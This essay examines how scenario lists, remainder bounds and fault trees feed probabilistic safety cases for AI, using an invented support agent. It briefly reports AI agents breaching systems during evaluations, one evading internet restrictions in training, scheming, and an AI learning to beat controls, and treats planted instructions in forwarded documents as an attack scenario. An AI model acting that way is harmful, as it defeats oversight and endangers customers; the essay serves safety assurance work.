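# Can a List of Deployment Scenarios Support a Probabilistic Safety Case for an AI System?

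## What a probabilistic safety case claims and what the scenario list does in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way and setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and, more recently, self-driving cars. In several of these industries, developers once only had to show that a design followed the rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system is safe, and reviewers treat it as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

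In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case for the most capable general-purpose AI systems into four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which all of this holds. They also report that some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The definition has settled, but people disagree about whether "safe enough" can be a number.

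For a probabilistic safety case, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Safety Cases*, 2024) ask the developer to estimate the probability that its AI systems cause a catastrophe during a fixed period of operation, the deployment window, and to show that this probability is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far stricter threshold of under one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A threshold is meaningful only for a specified harm and period, so the developer has to specify both before calculating anything. Here, severe harm is the particular outcome that the case is about, and the tolerance is the highest overall probability of severe harm per session that the case may allow. A session is one run of use from start to finish, such as a single support conversation.

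### The sum

Few developers could estimate that overall probability directly, because a system in general use is used in very different situations, and most of the danger may come from a few of them. It is therefore natural to divide use into scenarios. A deployment scenario is a described type of situation that may arise when the system is used, and that someone could recognise from records of that use. A partition divides all use into listed scenarios that do not overlap and a remainder, which is all use that fits none of them.

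Each scenario *i* then has a share, *w*ᵢ, which is the fraction of sessions that fall in it, and a harm rate, *p*ᵢ, which is the probability that a session in it ends in the severe harm. The remainder has its own share and harm rate, *w*₀ and *p*₀. The overall probability of severe harm per session is

P(severe harm) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ + *w*₀*p*₀

The equation is always true. If we sort a year's recorded sessions into groups, one for each scenario and one for the remainder, each group's share times its harm rate is the number of harmful sessions in that group divided by the total number of sessions. Adding these up gives all the harmful sessions divided by all the sessions. The result doesn't depend on anything about AI or on the quality of the list. The equation would hold exactly even if a developer listed only one scenario, "sessions on a Tuesday", and put everything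 else in the remainder.

The equation helps only if the developer can put an upper bound on every term, because the bound on the total is the sum of the bounds on the terms. The remainder has a crude upper bound of *w*₀, since *p*₀ cannot exceed 1. If the tolerance is one in a million, this bound is enough only when fewer than one session in a million falls outside the list. Otherwise the developer needs some reason to think that harm is rare even in situations nobody has described.

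If two scenarios in the partition overlap, the sum counts some harmful sessions twice and comes out too high, which is wasteful but errs on the safe side. If the list has a gap and the developer has left out the remainder, the sum comes out too low, and the arithmetic does not reveal the error. This is acceptable in ordinary hazard analysis. For example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) assesses risk within a defined operational envelope, scores each hazard by its probability times its severity, and repeats the exercise after each round of mitigation. The method is sensible for choosing which hazard to address first. As a claim about total risk, the result is conditional on use staying inside the envelope, because it omits *w*₀*p*₀.

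### An invented support agent

Suppose a company deploys an AI customer-support agent that reads messages, looks up accounts and pays refunds. The severe harm is a session in which large amounts of the company's money or large numbers of its customers' records go to someone with no right to them. The tolerance is one such session in a million. The developer sorts past support messages into three scenarios. All the numbers are made up.

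| Scenario | Share of sessions | Harm rate that would use up the whole tolerance by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Account questions (agent has read-only access) | 90% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| Refunds | 9.99% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Messages containing text planted by a third party | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Remainder | unknown | depends on its share |

The third row covers messages in which a customer forwards an invoice or email containing instructions that someone else has hidden there for the agent. Such a message might also be a refund request, which would put it in two rows. To avoid this, the developer in this example puts any message with hidden instructions in the third row, whatever else it contains.

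The row for planted text covers only one session in 10,000, but it deserves most of the attention. If planted text succeeds once in a hundred tries, it uses up the whole tolerance for harm, even if the agent never does harm anywhere else. Account questions are 9,000 times as common, so their harm rate has to be extremely low. The developer can begin to argue for such a low rate from the agent's narrow permissions. An agent with read-only access cannot make payments, although it could still leak records.

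Rounding can hide a small remainder even though the three listed shares add up to 100%. Shares tend to add up this way when someone sorts old records, because the sorter assigns every message to a listed scenario. If one session in 100,000 fell outside the list, the first share might be 89.999%, which the table would show as 90%. A harm rate of one in ten among those sessions would again use up the whole tolerance.

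A tolerance of one severe harm per million sessions still allows a high yearly risk if the company handles many sessions. Suppose it handles a million a year and the agent's rate of severe harm exactly equals the tolerance. The chance of a year with no severe harm is (1 − 0.000001) raised to the power of one million, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one severe harm, and the average would be one a year. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, the company would need a rate of about one in 100 million sessions. Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%, applied to a one-year window, would require about one in a billion.

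The 63% assumes that sessions are independent and that the rate stays constant all year. Clymer and colleagues discuss the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, for *n* separate groups of AI systems that might each cause a catastrophe, and they call it naive, partly because developers react to failed attempts. If a developer withdraws all its systems the first time it catches one making a competent attempt at catastrophe, the risk is the chance that there is any such attempt, times the chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught. If attempts are independent, the second chance is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. Where the developer catches nine attempts for every one that succeeds, this is 10%, however many sessions follow. They add that an AI system that fails without being caught may learn something about the controls and do better next time, which would raise the risk. For the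 support agent, the benefit of reacting depends on somebody noticing the near misses, so a company that does not look for planted text gets none.

### Frequencies and beliefs

The 63% figure also depends on reading "one in a million" as a long-run frequency, meaning how often the harm happens over a great many similar sessions. Probability can instead mean a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is, given the evidence, in a claim that may concern a single fact. Both kinds obey the same arithmetic, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which kind went into the sum.

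Suppose an engineer thinks it 90% likely that the agent's safeguards have no serious flaw, in which case severe harm never happens. She gives the other 10% to a flaw that would cause severe harm in one session in 100,000. Her average is one in a million, which equals the tolerance. Over a year's million sessions, she should put the chance of at least one severe harm at about 10%, compared with 63% for an agent whose rate is known to be one in a million. But if the flaw exists, the company should expect about ten severe harms that year rather than one. A board might reasonably decide differently about these two agents, even though their average rate is the same.

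For the support agent, the shares can be frequencies, at least for the period the records cover, because anyone with the records can count them. The harm rate for account questions can also be a frequency if the developer has enough sessions or realistic tests. The harm rate for planted text combines frequency and belief. Testers can attack the agent a thousand times and count their successes, but this gives only the success rate of testers' attacks. A news report, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, summarises an article in which OpenAI similarly says that the findings of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real work. To get from the testers' success rate to *p*₃, the developer has to rely on a belief about how real thieves compare with the testers. The harm rate in the remainder is nearly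 all belief. The records may include a few sessions that fit no scenario, but too few to measure how often a rare harm occurs, and under radical uncertainty, where nobody can conceive of all the relevant events, even a belief has little basis.

Developers can also put a probability on the argument itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the argument adequately supports the case's top claim. The score depends on confidence in every sub-claim and piece of evidence below that claim. It is useful, but it should not be read as a harm rate. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the agent's harm rate is below one in a million per session, but sets no limit on the rate in the other 5% of cases. The risk of harm in the next session can then be capped only at about 5%, which is 50,000 times the tolerance. Nobody would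 believe the agent does severe harm in one session out of twenty, but the developer still has to say how high the harm rate could be if the argument is wrong, because that possibility accounts for nearly all of the 5%.

### From a deployment decision to a set of claims

Clymer and colleagues lay out a sequence of steps for building the argument that supports the probability. They model these steps on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an engineering method for examining how each part of a system can fail and what each failure would cause.

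The developer first defines the deployment decision by specifying the AI models, other software and people that make up the system, and the setting it will operate in. For example, the decision might be to give 1,000 test users access through a chat console. Next, the developer replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaving the company's servers. The developer then states its deployment assumptions, which are claims about the setting that do not depend on how the AI behaves. One such assumption is that outsiders cannot steal the weights without an AI system's help, which outside auditors could test by attacking the company's security. The developer considers the AI's behaviour only after these steps. It splits the system into subsystems,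 assesses what each could do alone, and then assesses what they could do together.

For the support agent, the decision is to deploy it on the support line for a year, with specified permissions and a specified model version. The unacceptable outcomes are a bulk payment to a thief and a bulk release of customer records. The case assumes, among other things, that read-only access really is read-only and that the payment system enforces its refund limit whatever the agent requests. If the first assumption fails, the agent can move money while handling an account question, and the developer's estimate of the harm rate in the biggest row of the table no longer holds.

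Developers may assign a probability to each claim in the tree and combine them, though the framework does not require this. Where an argument needs both claims, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Where either of two events would be enough, it is P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]. Both rules allow for claims that depend on one another, which matters when a single weakness could defeat several safeguards.

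The framework's six steps divide the analysis by outcome and by subsystem. A scenario list divides it by situation of use, so one scenario can involve several outcomes and subsystems. The list is most relevant to what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically. Such an input may be too rare for evaluators to sample but common enough to appear in deployment. If planted text has its own row, the developer has to test it deliberately rather than wait for it to appear in a random sample, but this works only for dangers somebody thought to list.

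### Where practice stands in late 2026

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. Its top-level claim is qualitative. The researchers considered numerical thresholds but declined to use them because, they wrote, such thresholds could not yet be evaluated reliably for frontier AI, and tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist.

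They still keep the list, in which each entry names an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. A separate claim is that the overall breakdown of risk is adequate, meaning that it covers all the major areas and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. They do not assign a probability to kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, which are in effect the list's remainder. Instead, they ask the developer to monitor, to revise the case when something new appears, and to show that it can respond.

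The 2024 judgement is somewhat dated. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) still described comprehensive AI risk modelling as being in its infancy, and observed that researchers often build scenarios and quantify risk in separate streams of work, whereas the sum needs a risk estimate for each scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) appeared the same month, so work on quantification is at least progressing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes confidence bounds on harm rates among the statistical arguments a case can use, and warns that they are sensitive to biased data and to the assumptions that events are independent and rates stable. Its worked example is less encouraging, because a system passes when its risk score of 0.18 falls below the organisation's threshold of 0.25, but neither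 number is tied to an event or period.

A better example is the trial case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). Its top claim is properly probabilistic: a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, even with updates to the agent. But the case is unfinished and exists to try out a method. It argues only that once the controls are in place and the evidence has come in, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy.

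It is unclear whether any developer has published a numerical safety case for a deployed system, and the public examples do not suggest that one has. Google DeepMind, for example, published a safety case arguing that a model is incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case had no risk target, no argument that its list of threats was complete and no quantitative summary of the remaining risk.

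OpenAI has moved quickly since the security incidents of summer 2026, mostly on process. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI said they do not cover internal or external deployment, so a support agent already talking to customers would fall outside them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes a review process in which a second team member writes a dissenting report with an independent risk assessment, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Neither news report mentions a ceiling on the probability of harm.

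By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. This doesn't imply that each review includes a safety case. OpenAI signed up four outside organisations that month. Their first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases", according to a company statement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

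The 2024 judgement still looks right for catastrophic harm from a frontier model in open-ended use, since none of this work shows anyone reliably evaluating a numerical threshold of that kind. A narrow product with countable sessions and a well-defined harm is more promising, because the developer can bound some of the terms by counting. The reviewers of DeepMind's case want a risk target regardless, because they argue that safety requirements otherwise have no quantitative basis. A target is useful even where nobody can yet compute the total. Without the tolerance of one in a million, the support agent's developer could not know that a 1% failure rate, in a row covering one session in 10,000, was already too high.

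## Drawing up the list and finding what it leaves out

The support agent's three scenarios came from sorting past messages. Past messages are a reasonable place to start, but they show only what customers and thieves have already tried. The developer can find more scenarios by asking how each part of the system might go wrong, and by working back from the harm to its possible causes. Before doing either, the developer has to decide which uses of the system the list covers.

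### Fixing the boundary

The decision in the worked example is to put one model version on the support line for a year. A list of customer scenarios leaves out other sessions in which the agent could send out money or records. Before the first customer conversation, engineers will test the agent, perhaps with a live connection to the payment system, and some employees will try it out. After launch, engineers will run newer versions on real messages to compare them with the old one.

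The security incidents of 2026 show that this gap matters. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reported in October that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. Several of the best-documented cases did not involve customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that the OpenAI agents involved in the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents also happened during evaluations. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses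 internet curbs* (September 2026) describes an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during a training run. The Gazette does not give the setting of the Meta and Google breaches, so those may have happened in ordinary use.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these earlier stages, and it now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. A developer could also search the records from this monitoring for scenarios, much as it does with support conversations.

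The support agent's developer could set the scope to include every session in which the agent can reach the live payment system or real customer records, regardless of who is using it or why. This includes staff trials and comparisons of new versions, but excludes tests on invented accounts if the test system cannot reach the live one. The safety case should state that separation as a deployment assumption.

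Training runs are harder to include in the same sum. A run can last for weeks and involve many copies of a model, so "harm per session" has no clear meaning. A developer that trains its own model would do better to make a separate claim about training, with its own unit and tolerance, than to count a run as one session among a million.

### Searching forward from what could go wrong

The developer can search forward with failure modes analysis, going through the system part by part. Besides the model, the support agent has an account lookup, a payment tool and a procedure for handing difficult cases to staff. Suppose the lookup sometimes returns the wrong customer's record, and the agent reads it out to a stranger. A single leaked record would not amount to the severe harm, but someone with a script could cause that harm by sending the same request ten thousand times. The developer therefore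 adds scripted requests to the list of candidates, although no past message would have suggested them.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of harm by tracing the sequences of events that lead to it. It gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail through sequences of events that no one has mapped.

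Wisakanto and colleagues have the assessor go through *aspects* of the AI system instead of components, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its tools and permissions let it affect). One of the support agent's capabilities is following instructions in dozens of languages, which suggests a scenario where it receives messages in a language that the company's fraud filter does not cover. Its knowledge includes the refund policy, which suggests a scenario where customers ask it which claims go through without review.

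Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The bands are useful for ranking newly found scenarios, but they don't make it easier to show that the scenarios' contributions add up to less than a tight limit. If a scenario's contribution is between one in 10 million and one in a million, the developer has to use one in a million, which alone equals the support agent's tolerance.

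### Searching backward from the harm

A fault tree works backward from a harm. The engineer writes the harm at the top, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeats the question for each answer. Some causes are sufficient alone and others only in combination.

For a bulk payment to a thief, the first level of the tree has two branches. In one, the agent requests a single large refund and the payment system fails to enforce its limit. In the other, the agent pays many small refunds, each below the limit. The second branch exposes a gap in the safety case, because the developer defined severe harm as a session in which large amounts go to the wrong person. A thief could take the same money through 5,000 small claims in 5,000 sessions, none of which would meet that definition.

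The developer could change the definition to count a session as harmful if it is part of a larger theft. This closes the gap, but harmful sessions then come in clusters, so the yearly calculation is no longer valid because it assumes sessions are independent, and it is better to discover this while drawing the tree than after finishing the calculation.

Wisakanto and colleagues trace pathways both backward and forward, which makes sense because each direction has a weakness. A backward search can only start from harms already on the list of unacceptable outcomes, and someone searching forward may examine every part separately and never consider two modest faults happening together.

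### Searching the records

Records can correct both searches, because customers do things that engineers would not think of. The developer should read a random sample of sessions and also pick out odd ones, such as very long conversations and refunds that staff later reversed. In the worked example, these sessions include people closing a dead relative's account and resellers who manage hundreds of accounts. Both have honest reasons for requesting other people's records, so the agent has to tell them from thieves.

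Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation to see whether the methods meet SOTIF, a safety standard for automated driving. They found five techniques. The most common was deriving scenarios from recorded data. The others were asking experts, combining basic elements systematically, choosing values at random, and using software to search for values that score highly on some measure, such as danger.

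Methods that relied on recorded data concentrated on moving things such as vehicles and pedestrians, whereas those that used experts or systematic combination also covered the road surface, signs, roadworks and weather. Support records are probably similarly biased towards what the customer typed over the state of the systems behind the agent. For example, an outage in the fraud check may leave no trace in a conversation.

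Systematic combination is easy to try. If the developer lists four kinds of sender, five kinds of request, three kinds of attachment and two levels of permission, there are 120 combinations. Most are unremarkable, but one might be a scenario nobody had considered, such as an employee requesting a refund and attaching a forwarded email. However, the technique cannot supply a kind of sender or request that is missing from the original lists.

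Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that scenarios from existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. They say that completeness, which would mean modelling the whole real world, is infeasible but essential for calculating the remaining risk. Searching for more scenarios cannot resolve that conflict, either for cars or for support agents.

### How finely to divide

By now the developer has dozens of candidate scenarios, and many overlap. Merging too many of them hides differences in how dangerous they are. Suppose that 1% of refund requests ask for the money to go to a card or bank account other than the one that paid. These redirected refunds end in severe harm once in a thousand sessions, and other refunds never do. The harm rate for refunds as a whole is then one in 100,000, which is exactly the company's tolerance. If thieves become more active and redirected refunds rise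 to 5% of the total, the rate rises to one in 20,000, five times the tolerance, even though the agent has not changed.

Refunds are not a *uniform* scenario, because their harm rate depends on which refund sessions occur. If the developer gives redirected refunds their own row, an increase in them appears as a change in that row's share of sessions, which the company can measure by counting.

Splitting scenarios also has a drawback, because it can raise the upper bound on the total harm rate even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the developer has 30,000 independent, representative test sessions with no severe harm. A standard calculation gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of about 3 divided by the number of sessions, here one in 10,000. A 95% upper bound is computed by a method whose result falls below the true value at most 5% of the time. Now suppose the developer divides the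 same sessions into ten equally common scenarios of 3,000 each. The bound for each scenario is one in 1,000, and so is their weighted sum, which is ten times the bound from the undivided sessions.

The developer should split a scenario when it has a specific reason to think that some of the scenario's sessions are more dangerous than others and that the mix could change. Redirected refunds meet both conditions, while separating refunds for shoes from those for coats probably meets neither. Two scenarios are good candidates for merging when the same permissions and safeguards apply to both. For instance, if the company limits how many records anyone can request in a day, scripted requests can be merged with ordinary account questions, because the limit controls the size of a leak in both.

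Birkemeyer and colleagues distinguish between *logical* and *concrete* scenarios. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a car travelling through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A concrete scenario fixes every value, which testers need before they can run a trial. The rows of a safety case are logical scenarios. If driving at 60 km/h is much more dangerous than at 20, and testers run most of their trials at 20, the harm rate they measure will be wrong for the row as a whole. The developer's first choice of how finely to divide the rows is provisional, since later data may show that a row needs splitting.

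### A rule for assigning sessions

Next the developer writes a rule that puts each session in exactly one place. The simplest kind is an ordered list of descriptions, in which the first that fits decides the matter. For the support agent it might be:

1. The agent reads text containing instructions from someone other than the user or the company: *planted text*.
2. An employee is trying the agent out, or engineers are comparing versions: *trials*.
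3. The customer asks about someone else's account: *requests on another's behalf*.
4. The customer asks for a refund to a different card or bank account: *redirected refunds*.
5. The customer asks for any other refund: *ordinary refunds*.
6. The customer asks only about their own account: *account questions*.
7. Anything else: *remainder*.

The order prevents double counting, and planted text still takes precedence over everything else. The rule applies to the whole session, so a conversation that begins as an account question and turns into a refund request counts as a refund.

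The descriptions deliberately cover the situation and leave out what the agent did. If the fifth line were "the agent pays a refund", a session in which the agent wrongly paid a customer who had only asked for their balance would no longer count as an account question. The harm rate for account questions would then be too low, because it would leave out that error. The shares would also change whenever a new model behaved differently, even if the customers stayed the same.

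Sorters must be free to choose the last line, "anything else", or they will again force every session into a listed scenario. The developer can have two people sort the same few hundred sessions separately, with an explicit instruction to use "anything else" freely. Any sessions they sort differently show where the sorting rule is ambiguous.

Other sessions are hard to classify because a sorter may not see the hidden text. Suppose sorters find planted text in one session in 10,000 but miss it in another one in 10,000. The true share is then twice the recorded one, and the harm rate that would use up the tolerance falls from one in 100 to one in 200. The missed sessions are also counted in other rows, mostly account questions, the row that looked safest and where nobody expects an attack. If one in 100 of the missed sessions ends in severe harm, those sessions alone use up the whole tolerance.

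### Why an incomplete list can look complete

Feeling that the list is nearly complete is poor evidence that it is, though someone who has gone through all these steps is likely to feel that way. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice what is missing from a diagram of causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later chapter by the same researchers, gives the main figures.

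Researchers showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the missing causes would count them under "all other problems". The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

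| Group (number of people) | Average share given to "all other problems" | Share expected if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree (93) | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief (29) | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine (26) | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree (13) | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief (16) | 21.5% | 44.1% |

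Students who saw the first short tree should have raised "all other problems" by 39 percentage points but raised it by about 6. The mechanics should have raised it by 38 points but raised it by about 16. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, although the groups are too small to say how much better the mechanics really were. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

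In a second study, people who saw a short tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. This is worse for a safety case, because a list with gaps can lower someone's estimates of both the remainder and the total risk.

These people were judging a tree that somebody else had drawn, about a familiar machine. A developer who has spent weeks on their own list may be more alert to its limits, or more attached to it. The mechanics could also draw on years of repairs to recall what was missing, whereas nobody has 15 years' experience of thieves attacking AI support agents.

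*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) examined why people underestimate the "other" branch. One possible reason is availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come to mind easily. Another is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. A third is credibility, which Russo and Kolzow tested by varying how believable their cover story was. They identified availability as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, with ambiguity adding to the problem. A clear rule for assigning causes to branches reduces ambiguity, but it doesn't help people think of missing causes. For that, the developer needs examples from outside the team's memory, such as support records, other companies' incidents, and attacks by people who have not seen the list.

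### How the division changes the estimates

How a list is divided also affects the probabilities that people assign. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two branches. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest a general explanation, which is that people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In five studies, they found that estimates leaned towards an even split across the categories offered. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes eliciting such estimates, still showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain the effect.

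Suppose an engineer believes that planted text would cause 20% of the agent's severe harms, but the estimate she gives is halfway between this belief and an even split across the rows of the list. If planted text is one of four rows, the even split gives it 25% and she says 22.5%. If a colleague divides planted text into invoices, emails and images, it takes up three of six rows. The even split then gives it 50%, and her three estimates add up to 35%, even though neither the agent nor the thieves have changed.

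The halfway adjustment is an invented figure, and the effect may be weaker or absent. In 2003, a related experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich compared two wordings of the same question. Asking whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, and people's answers moved towards one half. Asking whether the week's hottest day would be Sunday suggests seven, and answers moved towards one seventh. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication, found the effect again for weather, mixed evidence for it in a question about sport, and no support for it in a question about business.

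The developer can avoid most of this by calculating each scenario's share from counts instead of asking people to estimate it. Harm rates in rare scenarios will still need judgement. For these, the developer can show separate groups of experts different divisions of the same scenarios and, if the answers differ, report them all. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* aims to reduce the effect of the division by modelling an estimate as a mixture of the person's support for an event and a prior belief. Neither approach helps with a scenario that is missing from every division.

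### An accident that five backups did not prevent

The reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency core cooling systems that its designers intended to be independent. But the cables controlling them ran too close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five systems. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and Slovic and colleagues include not anticipating them among the ways experts overlook or misjudge the paths to a disaster.

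In an invented example, each of the five systems fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10 billion times. But if a fire destroys all five once in every 10,000 times they are needed, the true figure is about a million times higher. An analyst who left the fire out of the tree would still have listed the outcome "all five systems fail", but would have missed the only likely cause.

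The developer could easily make the same mistake with the support agent. A large redirected refund might have to pass the agent's own checks, a fraud filter and a human reviewer. If all three rely on the customer record, a thief who alters the record first may get past all of them. The developer should therefore look for anything that several safeguards share, and give it a row if an attacker could tamper with it. The search should also cover people who are likely to make mistakes, such as a reviewer who approves 300 refunds an hour. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed what the reactor was doing and took the wrong actions, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room.

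In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a major analysis of accident probabilities. The committee that reviewed it three years later was certain that its error ranges were too narrow but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues note that the study set its ranges with a procedure known to produce overconfidence. In experiments, when people gave ranges that should have had a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value fell outside them 20% to 50% of the time. A developer who estimates a harm rate by judgment should expect the same overconfidence, so the upper end of the estimated range is not a safe upper bound.

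### Treating discovery as part of the case

In January 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposed a way to argue for safety without listing every hazard before the system operates. It describes such a complete list as infeasible for AI, because new capabilities and risks come to light only after testing that resembles deployment. It recommends a "discovery-driven" pattern, in which the developer keeps testing, explains each new hazard, mitigates it and updates the case. The argument's credibility then depends on how well the developer can revise it, rather than on whether it was exhaustive at the start.

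The top claim in the paper's outline is that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain context, under certain controls. Three arguments support it: the developer enforces the controls, explains and mitigates a known risk such as prompt leakage, and shows by testing after the mitigation that the risk rate is below a threshold, within a confidence interval. The developer also documents the continuing search and connects its results to monitoring.

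This is good practice, but it does not make the number more complete, because the tests measure a rate only for the situations that testers include. The pattern gives no rate for situations they have yet to discover. It also lists completeness of evaluation coverage among the qualities the evidence should have, which brings back the original difficulty of showing that nothing has been left out.

Discovery can support a numerical claim only if the developer knows how much harm happens *before* each discovery. The expected number of severe harms a year from undiscovered scenarios is roughly

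(new dangerous scenarios per year) × (sessions in each before someone notices and fixes it) × (harm rate in those sessions)

Suppose one new scenario appears during the support agent's first year. It accounts for one session in 10,000, or about eight a month, and one in ten of those sessions ends in severe harm. If the developer takes a month to notice and fix it, the expected number of severe harms is about 0.8. The tolerance allows an average of one a year, so this scenario alone would account for most of that, and two such scenarios would exceed it. If the developer takes only a day, the expected number is about 0.03.

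The developer can measure how long staff take to notice a new attack by planting harmless imitations. The number of new scenarios per year is harder to estimate, because past records tend to miss rare ones. The harm rate in a scenario that nobody has described is harder still to estimate, and more testing of known scenarios will not reveal it. The developer can sometimes limit that rate without knowing the scenario, by restricting what the agent can do. For example, if the payment system enforces a daily cap that the agent cannot change, no message, listed or not, can get the agent to exceed it.

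## Measuring how much real use falls outside the list

The support agent's developer now has six scenarios and a rule for assigning sessions to them, but no figure for *w*₀, the share of sessions in the remainder. To estimate it, the developer freezes the list and the rule, then samples sessions that arrive after the freeze, so that none of them were used in drawing up the list. Sorters apply the rule to the sample, and the developer counts the sessions they put under "anything else".

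### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the sorters go through *n* sessions and every one fits a listed scenario. The remainder may still exist, because a small share can easily fail to show up in a sample. If its true share is *w* and the sessions are independent, the chance that all *n* fit the list is (1 − *w*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *w* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *w*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *w* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

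If the true share were any larger than that, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

For 100,000 sessions, about five weeks of the company's traffic, the bound is 3 in 100,000. If every unlisted session ended in severe harm, a remainder of that size would produce 30 times the tolerance of one in a million. The developer could close the gap by collecting three million fresh sessions without finding an unlisted one, which would take three years at the company's current volume, or by finding an independent argument that at most one unlisted session in 30 ends in severe harm. Either way, the remainder alone could use up the whole tolerance. Reserving nine tenths of it for the listed scenarios would require 30 million sessions, or an argument that at most one unlisted session in 300 ends in severe harm.

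A sample with a few unlisted sessions still gives an upper bound on their share of use, though a looser one. The bound is calculated the same way, as the largest share that would give a sample of that size at least a 5% chance of containing that few or fewer.

| Unlisted sessions found in 100,000 | 95% upper bound on the remainder's share | Highest harm rate in the remainder that keeps within the tolerance |
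|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 100,000 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 100,000 | 1 in 47 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 1 in 63 |
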